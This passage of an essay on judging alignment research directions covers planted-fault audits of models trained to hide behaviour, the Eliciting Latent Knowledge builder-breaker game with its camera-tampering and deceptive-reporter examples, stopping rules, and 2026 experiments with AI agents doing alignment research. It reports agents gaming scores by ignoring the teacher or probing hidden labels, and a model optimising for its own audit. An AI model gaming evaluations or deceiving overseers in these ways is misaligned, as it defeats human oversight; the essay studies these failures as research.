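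Test results also depend heavily on how researchers plant the fault. Some models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Continuing raw text with the second model's help exposed the behaviour in 83–87% of investigations of document-trained models, but helped much less with conversation-trained ones. Tools that examine or change internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on comparable conversation-trained models. A team that tested its tools only on document-trained models would have greatly overestimated how well they work.

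Neither type of training closely resembles the way a fault might arise by accident, so success at finding planted faults is only moderate evidence that the same methods would find natural ones. The scoring is also generous, because the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses, whereas a company would have to investigate all ten. Researchers could include some models with no planted fault to measure how often a tool leads people to report a fault that isn't there.

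### Searching for counterexamples

Theorists can test an idea before anyone can build it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, rejects an algorithm if its researchers can think of any plausible way it would eventually fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this process as a game. A builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and a breaker looks for a case in which it would fail. If the breaker finds one, the builder must propose something else.

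*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A clever enough plan could involve swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera, and the video would still look good. The builder therefore wants to train a "reporter" that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using everything the system has worked out.

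| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on simple cases where people know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones | The reporter learns to say what a person watching the video would believe, which is right in every simple case and wrong when people cannot see the tampering |
| Let one person control the vault and try to fool the others, then train the reporter on that person's answers | The reporter learns to reason like an extremely thorough person, and still misses tampering that relies on physics no person understands |
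| Use AI assistants to teach people more, so that they can answer harder questions | Training gives the system knowledge that would need far more computation to teach to people |

To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the system understood the question and knowingly gave a plainly wrong answer. The builder can reply that the breaker's story contradicts itself or could not happen. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano describes a case where he thought he had found a counterexample to a method that searches for descriptions of the world that people can understand. But his story required an AI system to simulate in full detail a world that contained the computer running the simulation, which is impossible. He found a less extreme version that avoided the contradiction, and went back to looking for a better method.

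One algorithm's failure is weak evidence about a direction, so the breaker tries to defeat a whole family of algorithms at once. The Alignment Research Center did this in a contest in early 2022. It received 197 proposals for training an honest reporter and paid out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000–20,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample the center had listed so far. The center then described counterexamples to the main families of proposals, which included about 90% of the entries. For example, several people suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers change when the world changes but the video does not. A dishonest reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

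Many entrants converged on the same ideas, which surprised the organisers, who had already considered most of them. This is stronger evidence against those families of ideas than one group's failure would be, though the organisers also decided what counted as a counterexample.

The method is quick because nobody has to run an experiment, but it can reject ideas that would work in practice. The failure that the breaker describes may require a kind of AI system that nobody will ever build, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that it may miss methods that exploit the structure of realistic systems. The method can also let a bad idea through if the breaker doesn't think of a way it could fail. Christiano hopes for an algorithm that people have tried and failed to break for several years, though he does not expect a proof that it is safe. He would then want people to test it in practice.

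### Barrier results

A counterexample can show that one method, or a family of similar ones, fails. A barrier result is a proof that no method of a certain type can solve a problem. One of the best-known barrier results is about whether P, the class of problems that computers can solve quickly, equals NP, the class whose solutions they can check quickly.

In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every computer access to an oracle, a device that instantly answers one fixed type of question. They found an oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different:

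- **Equal.** The oracle solves any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. It is so powerful that a computer which uses it can solve quickly everything that it can check quickly.
- **Different.** The oracle recognises secret strings of bits. Anyone who has a secret string of n bits can check it with one question, but finding it may require trying nearly all 2ⁿ possibilities.

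Many proofs about computation have one machine simulate another step by step. Such a proof remains valid if both machines can use the same oracle. But P and NP are equal with one oracle and differ with another, so no proof of this type can show either that they are equal or that they differ.

Theorists could therefore stop looking for such proofs, but they did not have to give up on the problem. In 1990 they used a technique that this barrier does not cover to prove a major theorem about interactive proofs, in which a weak computer questions a powerful but untrustworthy one. Christiano hopes that alignment research can produce a similar barrier. If he cannot find a method that works in the worst case, he would like to find a simple hard case that shows why.

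One possible barrier already affects the Alignment Research Center's plans. According to its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals only which outputs it gives for which inputs. A neural network is a program, so if someone scrambled its weights in this way, researchers could learn nothing else by studying the finished network, however good their tools were. The center therefore wants to watch a network during training and record each structure as it forms.

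This is a good argument against promising that people can always understand a finished network, but not against interpretability in general, because it does not show that ordinary training scrambles networks in this way. Linear probes work well on many ordinarily trained networks, so much of what those networks contain is evidently readable.

### Predictions written down in advance

All of these tests are more informative if researchers first write down what they expect, how likely they think it is and what result would make them change course. Otherwise they can choose a flattering measure afterwards. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good on any one measure. If a team tries 20 independent measures, the chance that the method looks good on at least one is

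1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If a team names one measure before running a test at the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance of a false positive stays at 5%. DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was informative partly because the result contradicted a specific expectation.

A vague prediction is a much weaker test of whether a direction is working. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. They gave no probability and did not define "significant progress", so almost any year of competent work could have counted as success.

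Christiano later left the Alignment Research Center and returned as its executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He calls its current approach a falsifiable bet and says that if it fails, there is a significant chance that the team will know within 6–12 months. A colleague describing the programme writes that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". These statements are much better than the 2021 one, but they still don't specify which example or date would count as failure.

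The center's work could support a more exact prediction. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple network from its weights alone. When the weights are random, this usually takes less computation than running the network on many random inputs. The algorithm does not yet work in general for trained networks, whose weights contain structure that it would have to take into account. To make a prediction that an outsider could check, the researchers could name a small trained network, a level of accuracy and a date, then give the probability that they will reach that accuracy by then with less computation than random sampling.

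Researchers can make their predictions about a direction look good by choosing safe ones. They can also follow a plan so closely that they ignore a valuable surprise, such as the malicious answers from models trained on insecure code. When a prediction fails, researchers should ask what they misunderstood before deciding whether to stop pursuing the direction.

### Which step should come first?

Most projects have several steps that must all succeed. Steinhardt recommends starting with the one that yields the most information per unit of time. He used to start with the easy steps, as people are tempted to do, and often had to throw the work away when a later step proved impossible.

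A simple model makes this exact. Suppose that a team learns whether a step has worked only when the step is finished, and that it stops at the first failure. Step i takes tᵢ weeks and succeeds with probability pᵢ. Now take two neighbouring steps, i and j, and let q be the probability that the project gets as far as these two. The expected time spent on them is

i first: q(tᵢ + pᵢtⱼ)

j first: q(tⱼ + pⱼtᵢ)

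Swapping them does not affect the time spent on any other step. The earlier steps have already happened, and the team reaches the later ones only if i and j both succeed, which is equally likely in either order. Step i should therefore come first if

tᵢ + pᵢtⱼ < tⱼ + pⱼtᵢ,

which is the same as

(1 − pᵢ) / tᵢ > (1 − pⱼ) / tⱼ.

The best plan is to sort the steps by their chance of failure per week, (1 − p)/t, where p is a step's chance of success and t is the number of weeks it takes, and start with the highest. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* calculates the expected saving for two steps but warns that with more steps one would have to compare every possible order. That comparison is unnecessary because swapping any two adjacent steps that are in the wrong order saves time on average.

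| Step | Chance of success (p) | Weeks (t) | (1 − p)/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.175 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 |

The rule gives the order C, B, A. Its expected length, compared with two alternatives, is:

C, B, A: 1 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 1 = 3.58 weeks

A, C, B (most likely to succeed first): 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 4 = 4.06 weeks

B, C, A (least likely to succeed first): 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 1 = 4.48 weeks

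The project has a 16% chance of success whatever order the steps are in, and the order affects only how soon the team discovers a failure. Starting with B, the riskiest step, is the worst of these three plans because B takes so long. "Do the hardest part first" is good advice only if the hard part doesn't take too long to test.

A team can save more time by testing part of a step early. Suppose that a one-week pilot of step B would reveal half of its possible failures. The pilot then has a 65% chance of success, and the remaining three weeks have a 0.3/0.65 ≈ 46% chance. Doing C, the pilot, the rest of B and then A takes

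1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.65 × 3 + 0.18 × 1 = 2.95 weeks

on average. Steinhardt gives the example of inspecting a few thousand items from a dataset before spending weeks preparing all of it.

The probabilities are only guesses, but moderate errors in them often add little time. If step B had a 70% chance of success, the best order would be C, A, B, which would take 3.76 weeks, and the team's original plan would take 3.82. The best order can also depend on when failures become visible. Steinhardt compares an easy task that takes half an hour and has a 90% chance of success with a hard one that takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If failure shows only at the end of a task, the easy task should come first because its chance of failure per hour is higher (0.20 against 0.15). If failure can show at any moment, the relevant rate is −ln(p)/t, where p is the chance of success and t is the time in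 hours, and the hard task should come first (0.23 against 0.21).

A more serious problem is deciding what a failed step means. A team that has tried one version of an idea may have tested a tiny fraction of the possible versions, so when one fails, Steinhardt always asks why and whether the others would fail for the same reason. He once spent months on several approaches before realising that they all failed for the same reason, though he had enough data to see this after a couple of weeks. He reports making little progress for more than a year before adopting his method, then finishing a project every four months on average. This is one person's experience, and he had made other changes too.

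### Errors to expect from each test

The tests are prone to different errors, so a team will often learn more by combining two of them than by repeating one. For example, planting a fault gives the team a known answer against which to score both a method and its baseline.

| Test | How it can condemn a good direction | How it can spare a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task | The task does not need what the method does well | The method exploits quirks of the task |
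| Time limit | The idea needs longer to produce a result | A quick but minor result earns more time |
| Strong baseline | The older method has had years more improvement | Researchers put too little effort into the older method |
| Random baseline | The score is insensitive to what the method learned | Beating a random network is too easy |
| Planted fault | A weak investigator uses a good tool badly | The tool detects traces of how researchers planted the fault |
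| Search for counterexamples | The failure requires conditions that will never occur | Nobody thinks of the right counterexample |
| Barrier result | People apply it to methods that it does not cover | A barrier exists, but nobody has found it |
| Written prediction | The prediction was too ambitious, or the value lay in a surprise | The prediction was too safe |
| Most informative step first | People mistake one poor attempt for proof that a step is impossible | Overconfidence puts the fatal step last |

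## When should a direction be dropped, and when is persistence justified?

After a failed test, a team has to decide whether to try another version of the idea or work on something else. It may lose a good direction by leaving too early, but staying too long wastes years of work. Philosophers of science were arguing about a rule for this decision long before alignment research existed.

### Predictions and patches

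The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists were often right to keep a theory after a failed prediction. They always test a theory together with other assumptions, such as ones about their instruments, and the mistake may lie in one of those. He therefore judged whole research programmes, series of theories that share the same central claims while the other assumptions change. In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he calls a programme progressive as long as it "keeps predicting novel facts with some success", and degenerating if its supporters only explain facts that are already known.

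The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives two of Lakatos's examples. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, they found an explanation that protected the theory but led to no successful new predictions.

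Lakatos accepted a patch if it led to a new prediction. By his standard, Google DeepMind's suspicion that its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had seen too little chat data was a good patch, because it implied that training them on more chat data would close the gap with the linear probe. The extra training closed only about half of the gap. One such episode cannot settle whether a direction is degenerating, but a list of ten patches and their results would be strong evidence.

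Another warning sign, which Lakatos described in his criticism of Rudolf Carnap, is that research drifts away from the problem it set out to solve. Carnap wanted to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. He ran into smaller problems, solved some of them and found further problems inside the rest. His programme looked active, but in Lakatos's view it ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. In the extreme case, researchers solve only problems that their own research created. An alignment direction could produce papers for years in this way, for example if each new SAE design only repaired faults in earlier ones.

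### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos did not want critics to dismiss young programmes, and he warned that even one lagging badly behind its rivals might recover. Paul Feyerabend replied in a 1970 essay, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, that apparent decline may be the start of a much longer period of advance, so Lakatos's standard can't be used to decide when to stop unless it includes a time limit. But whatever the limit, one can ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" A limit can also lead people to condemn a good programme too early, which was Lakatos's own complaint about people who reject a theory after one failure.

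Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists. He thought people could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they did not deny its poor public record or deceive themselves about the risk. He added that journals should reject their papers and research foundations should not fund them, so in most cases they could continue only in private.

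The distinction between appraisal and advice is sound, but it doesn't help a research leader decide whether to drop a direction. Lakatos's remarks about journals and foundations are advice, so Feyerabend's objection applies to them. A foundation needs to know when to start refusing funding, and Lakatos said only that such decisions need common sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open.

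It also describes a case in which Lakatos's circle judged a research programme too early. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme of explaining IQ differences between groups by their environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large IQ differences between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. A foundation that followed Urbach's verdict might have stopped funding the environmental programme shortly before its greatest success.

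The most useful part of Lakatos's reply is his demand for a public record of how rival programmes are doing. MIRI's 2017 programme could not meet that demand because it was secret.

### How much should years without success count?

Probability theory offers a better answer to Feyerabend, because the right time to wait depends on how quickly a good direction would be expected to succeed. Suppose that a direction has a probability p of being viable, which here means that it can eventually succeed. If it is viable, successes arrive at random at a rate of λ per year, as in the arrival-rate model. If it is not, none ever comes. After t years without a success,

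P(viable) = p e^(−λt) / (p e^(−λt) + 1 − p).

Let p be 0.4 and t be 4 years. For a fast direction, with λ = 0.5, and a slow one, with λ = 0.1, the results are

fast: 0.4 × 0.135 / (0.4 × 0.135 + 0.6) ≈ 8%

slow: 0.4 × 0.670 / (0.4 × 0.670 + 0.6) ≈ 31%

Both teams have gone four years without success, but the fast direction is about 92% likely to be dead and the slow one only about 69%. A viable slow direction would have a 67% chance of producing nothing in four years, so the lack of success is weak evidence against it. It would take 20 years without success to lower the probability that it is viable to 8%. A slow direction is therefore hard to distinguish from a dead one for years, and until then neither supporters nor critics have much evidence for their view.

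In practice, teams rarely know how quickly a viable direction would succeed. If fast and slow are equally likely for a viable direction, the chance that the direction is viable falls to about 21% after four years without success. About 83% of that remaining chance comes from the possibility that the direction is slow. The team should therefore expect any success to come later than it first thought, and be suspicious of a plan that still has results arriving soon.

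Researchers can learn sooner whether a direction is viable if they count intermediate results. Suppose that a viable direction would take ten years on average to reach its goal, but would yield a correct and surprising prediction every two years on average. Four years without such a prediction would then be as informative as four years without success in a direction that would take two years on average to succeed. This is a good reason to follow Lakatos in tracking new predictions. But this method works only if viable directions produce them at that rate, and a team can easily convince itself afterwards that its own direction is an exception.

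### The effect of a deadline

A direction can be viable and still succeed too late. Suppose that the results will be useful only if they come within three more years, perhaps because AI developers will by then have built the systems that the research was meant to make safe. The chance of success in time is the chance that the direction is viable multiplied by 1 − e^(−3λ):

fast: 0.083 × 0.777 ≈ 6%

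slow: 0.309 × 0.259 ≈ 8%

The slow direction is almost four times as likely to be viable, but only slightly more likely to succeed before the deadline. The table shows how the chances of success depend on the time left, and compares both directions with untried ones, which also have a 40% chance of being viable.

| Time left | Fast, after 4 years without success | Slow, after 4 years without success | New fast direction | New slow direction |
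|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 3% | 16% | 4% |
| 3 years | 6% | 8% | 31% | 10% |
| 10 years | 8% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| No deadline | 8% | 31% | 40% | 40% |

With three years left, a team should leave either old direction if it can find a new fast one of equal value. If every alternative is slow, a team already on a slow direction gains much less by switching, which raises its chance of success only from 8% to 10%. If the team also needs a year to learn the new subject, it has two years left to use it and its chance is about 7%, so it should stay. Whether to drop a direction can depend more on the alternatives than on the direction's record.

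The calculation gives no value to work that is unfinished at the deadline, which underrates slow directions if other people could build on their partial results. The deadline is also uncertain. A team that thinks three years and ten years are equally likely should average the two rows, which gives the old slow direction 14% and the old fast one 7%.

### Economic models of when to stop

Economists have studied similar decisions for decades, in models where people choose between a safe option and a risky one whose quality they can learn only by trying it. A well-known example is by Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005). The simplest stopping rule of this kind needs only a few assumptions. Let a year of work cost c, and let the first success be worth V and end the project. A team that continues for a short time gains pλV per year on average, where p is now its current probability that the direction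 is viable. It should stop when that gain no longer covers the cost, which happens when p falls to

p* = c / (λV).

If a success is worth 40 times the cost of a year's work, a team should leave the fast direction when its chance of being viable falls to 5%, which takes about 5.1 years. It should work longer on the slow direction, about 6.9 years, but leave while the chance that it is viable is still 25%. If a success is worth only 20 times the yearly cost, the team should leave the fast direction after 3.6 years and never start the slow one.

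This answers Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer, because at some point another month costs more than it is likely to bring. But the answer is only as reliable as the estimates of p, λ and V, and people in alignment disagree widely about all three. The formula can still show what a supporter must believe to justify continuing. For example, someone who wants to stay with the slow direction for 15 years must think a success would be worth about 77 times the yearly cost.

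These calculations treat a direction as a single idea. In practice, a team that fails can often try another approach to the same problem, and it may not know whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this situation. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the solver can put effort into thinking of new ones. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan is to try each approach for the same amount of time, then drop it for good. That time is longer when successes come slowly or new ideas take more effort to find.

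When a problem's difficulty is unknown, it can be right to return to an approach after dropping it. In one of Wu's examples, each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed twice as fast if it is easy. The solver should work on one approach for 1.06 units of time and, if it fails, try a second for just as long. When the solver switches, the first approach's chance of being valid has dropped to 41%. If the second fails too, the first approach's chance rises to 43%, because the problem now looks harder and the first failure is therefore weaker evidence against that approach. The solver should then divide time between the two for a short while before looking for a third.

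When a method fails a test, it helps to check whether another method has worked on the same problem. If every method fails, the test may just be hard. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a simple linear probe identified harmful requests almost perfectly, so the difficulty of the task probably doesn't explain why the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed.

Wu also finds that the solver should never stop looking for new approaches if even the hard version of the problem is solvable, but should stop after a limited number if the hard version is impossible. The first finding doesn't justify persisting forever with a real problem, because in the model only finding new ideas uses resources and the solver has nothing else to do. The result about returning to earlier approaches is more relevant to alignment. Wu also cites a model by Carnehl and Schneider in which people return to their first approach because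 they are running out of time to find a better one.

Wu also considers an entrepreneur who does all the work of thinking up new approaches but shares the reward with an investor. In the model, the entrepreneur stays too long with each approach and tries too few new ones. Researchers on grants may be in a similar position, since they have to learn a new subject themselves while most of the benefit of better alignment goes to other people. If so, they will tend to persist too long even when they reason well. The model does not measure the size of this effect among real researchers.

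### Why late successes are misleading

People who defend a struggling direction often point to ideas that succeeded after a long wait. One of the longest waits was for stellar parallax. If the Earth moves around the Sun, as Nicolaus Copernicus argued in 1543, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year. Astronomers did not detect this shift until 1838, almost three centuries later, because it was too small for earlier instruments.

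Astronomers were right to keep Copernicus's theory even though they didn't detect stellar parallax until 1838, because they had other evidence for it. His followers had predicted the phases of Venus, for example, while supporters of a rival theory explained them only afterwards. Astronomers had regarded the Earth's motion as established long before 1838. This history supports keeping a theory that fails one test but passes others, and gives little support for persisting with a research direction that has yet to pass any. Detecting parallax also required better telescopes and measuring techniques. An astronomer who spent a career looking for it around 1600 would have been right about the Earth's motion and still found nothing. When a direction depends on tools that don't exist yet, it is better to set the work aside and decide in advance what improvement would justify returning to it.

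Famous examples also make persistence seem to succeed more often than it does, because people rarely write histories of directions that never worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers continue with 1,000 directions that have gone ten years without success, and 2% eventually succeed. If people remember 90% of the successes but only 1% of the failures, they will remember 18 successes and about 10 failures. Someone who judges from memory would then think that persistence works about 65% of the time instead of 2%.

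Several unfashionable subjects in AI have later become important. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that generating language was once a niche topic and now practically defines AI, and that reinforcement learning went from deeply unfashionable to extremely popular in 2022. The essay concludes that it is wiser to judge interpretability claim by claim than to dismiss the whole area. That is reasonable advice, but these examples leave out subjects that stayed unfashionable, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely any particular one is to recover. A revival also does not show that everyone who persisted before it used their time well, because some of them may have worked on versions of the idea that never succeeded.

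### Do alignment researchers give up too early or too late?

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommended measurable tasks and short time limits for interpretability research. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, objected to the reasoning behind this advice. Ngo thinks people who choose projects by expected impact tend to miss important scientific contributions, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

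Newton and Darwin make it plausible that nobody can describe the benefits of some breakthroughs in advance, though they can't show how often curiosity leads to one, because both are remembered for succeeding. If that is true of alignment, a funder who requires a convincing plan for impact will reject some of the best work. One critic replied to Ngo that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field had set this aim aside to improve scores. He admitted that such explanations are easy to construct in hindsight.

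Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants some of the field to do it. But it expects that too many researchers already do, because they find such work the most appealing. It also thinks that many researchers persist too long with unproductive work, and that great ideas are harder to identify than to persevere with. The two-week limit is meant to make people decide consciously whether to continue. A team that still has ideas or sees signs of progress can go on.

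Nanda's team's main example of the value of a concrete task is Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests. But Jack Lindsey, who led that work, says such tasks help him mainly as a final check, and he is wary of focusing on them too much during the research. His group starts with an interesting question or odd behaviour and explores freely until it understands what is happening. Nanda's team considers the group unusually successful at this and agrees that it can relax the rules, but doubts that most researchers could do the same. The group's success is evidence against applying strict limits to all research, but it doesn't show what would work for everyone.

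It is also evidence against the claim in *the pragmatic interpretability trap* that researchers must commit either to understanding models or to improving a measured result, because if they pursue both they will neglect understanding. Lindsey's group did both. A team whose funding depends on the measured result still faces this danger.

Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, disagreed with Ngo about small gains. Shah thinks nearly all progress comes from incremental work, so people who believe such work could be enough should usually favour it. His example was monitoring what models write in their reasoning, which might prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure beforehand that it would. Ngo prefers research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He does not think everyone will die without a deep theory of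 intelligence, and he puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. But he thinks relying on small gains means relying on luck, and that much of this work could turn out to be useless or harmful.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain part of the dispute. Nanda's team bases its advice partly on the view that AGI may come fairly soon. In the table above, cutting the time left from ten years to three lowers the old slow direction's chance of success from 20% to 8%. But even people who expected AGI in 30 years could disagree about whether small gains add up.

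Nanda's team and Ngo disagree less about the size of the largest payoffs than about the current mix of work. Nanda's team grants that curiosity-driven research may produce the greatest breakthroughs, but thinks that interpretability has too much of it. Ngo mainly criticizes the wider field of AI safety, much of which he thinks no longer even tries to solve alignment. Both could be right, because they are partly talking about different groups of people.

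Ngo and Shah have a more fundamental disagreement about how much small improvements help. Shah grants that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he expects small improvements to reduce the risk substantially overall. Ngo is unsure whether many of them help at all. More evidence about how long researchers persist would not settle this, because a team can stop at the right time and still have worked on something that made no difference.

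Teams that set time limits could test the claim that researchers persist too long by recording which projects they extended and what came of them. They would also need to continue a few randomly chosen projects that they would normally have dropped. Otherwise they couldn't estimate how many of the dropped projects would have succeeded.

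## Will AI systems that do research make alignment progress more predictable?

When to drop a research direction depends on how quickly a good one would succeed, and estimates of that speed come from research done by people. In 2026 AI systems began to solve hard research problems largely on their own. The clearest cases are in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. AI agents have also done well on alignment problems where the result can be measured, but much of alignment research doesn't produce results that can be measured this way.

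### Decades-old problems in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. One manuscript presents a solution to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a nearly 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports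 that the model took about 88 hours to solve it, plus 17 to formalise and check the proof.

Mathematicians resolve about 0.6% of open conjectures a year, judging by the list that AI Impacts collected. At that rate they would settle 24 of 4,000 problems in a year, so 372 results are more than 15 years' worth. The comparison is rough, because some of the results are partial and the conjectures on that list are probably more famous and harder than most of the 4,000. But even if only a third of the results counted, they would equal five years of progress.

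Forecasters who use a problem's age are really using it as evidence of difficulty. Suppose that half of all new problems are easy, with a 5% chance of a solution each year, and half are hard, with a 0.5% chance. If a problem is still open after 50 years, the chance that it is an easy one has fallen to

e^(−2.5) / (e^(−2.5) + e^(−0.25)) ≈ 10%.

Fifty years of failed attempts are a good reason to expect a long wait if the same kind of mathematician keeps trying, but a much weaker reason once a solver with different strengths appears, because none of those attempts were its own. Researchers could measure how much a problem's age still matters by comparing the model's success rates on the older and newer problems among the 4,000.

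Errors in such forecasts also no longer cancel out. If every problem had its own constant rate, some solutions would come earlier than expected and others later. One new AI model raised the rate for thousands of problems at once, so forecasts based on past rates were all wrong in the same direction. The change was also fast. In February 2026, OpenAI solved five of ten unpublished research problems (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*). By August it had solved ten well-known open problems with about $2,000 of computing (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). People can test an existing model on a sample of problems to estimate what share of the rest it will solve, but if the model doesn't exist yet, they have to forecast its abilities.

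These results may also help explain why research stalls. An OpenAI model that was not built for mathematics solved the 80-year-old unit distance problem, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Noga Alon, whom OpenAI quotes, thought it fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had considered it, so neglect does not explain the delay. He also found the answer surprising, because the number of pairs can grow faster than expected, which means that anyone trying to prove the expected answer was trying to prove something false.

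Nate Soares argued that some research cannot go faster because it needs years of concentrated thought by one person. A model produced the Navier–Stokes proof in less than four days. Some steps may still have to come one after another, but how long each step takes evidently depends on who or what does it. This only partly answers Soares, because his main worry was about problems that nobody has defined well, and these mathematical problems all had exact statements.

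Checking was a bottleneck even for exact mathematical statements. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one sign error broke an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, and a company representative said it had published about half of the results without full verification (Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). One person spending a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to read all 722. Mathematicians can avoid much of that work when a proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Alignment researchers have no equivalent for most of their claims.

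### AI agents working on alignment

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), asked whether AI agents could improve the training of a strong model whose only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Both models were small, and on the main task the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The measure was the share of the performance gap recovered,

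PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score that the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which shared findings and code with one another, then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and costing about $18,000. The copies also succeeded with many approaches that the researchers had expected to fail, which is further evidence that experts are poor at ranking untested ideas.

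The comparison favors the agents, who worked far more hours and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Other tasks are a better test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system, the score rose by half a point, within the noise. Anthropic suspects that its trial was too simple, but also found that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

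Some agents scored well without solving the problem. One ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer to each maths question, which was usually right. Others worked out hidden labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but had not predicted the tricks.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. Other AI models rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model,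 and an automatic check disqualified those that damaged general ability.

The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed. It combined results from three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve on all of them to score above zero. The best method for each problem closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). Each of these methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

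Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and each of the agents' figures is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own, a result more relevant to choosing directions.

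In the most ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same automated audit that was then used to score the result, so the real difference between the two versions may be larger. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

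For problems like these, cheap agents should make success easier to forecast. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a good method. Ten attempts then have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 150 attempts have

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

The scores in the August experiment also rose through many small improvements, a kind of trend that forecasters can extend. But with more attempts, some useless method is more likely to pass by luck, as also happens when researchers try many measures. A team that runs more attempts therefore needs a stricter final test that the agents cannot see.

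### Research that nobody can score

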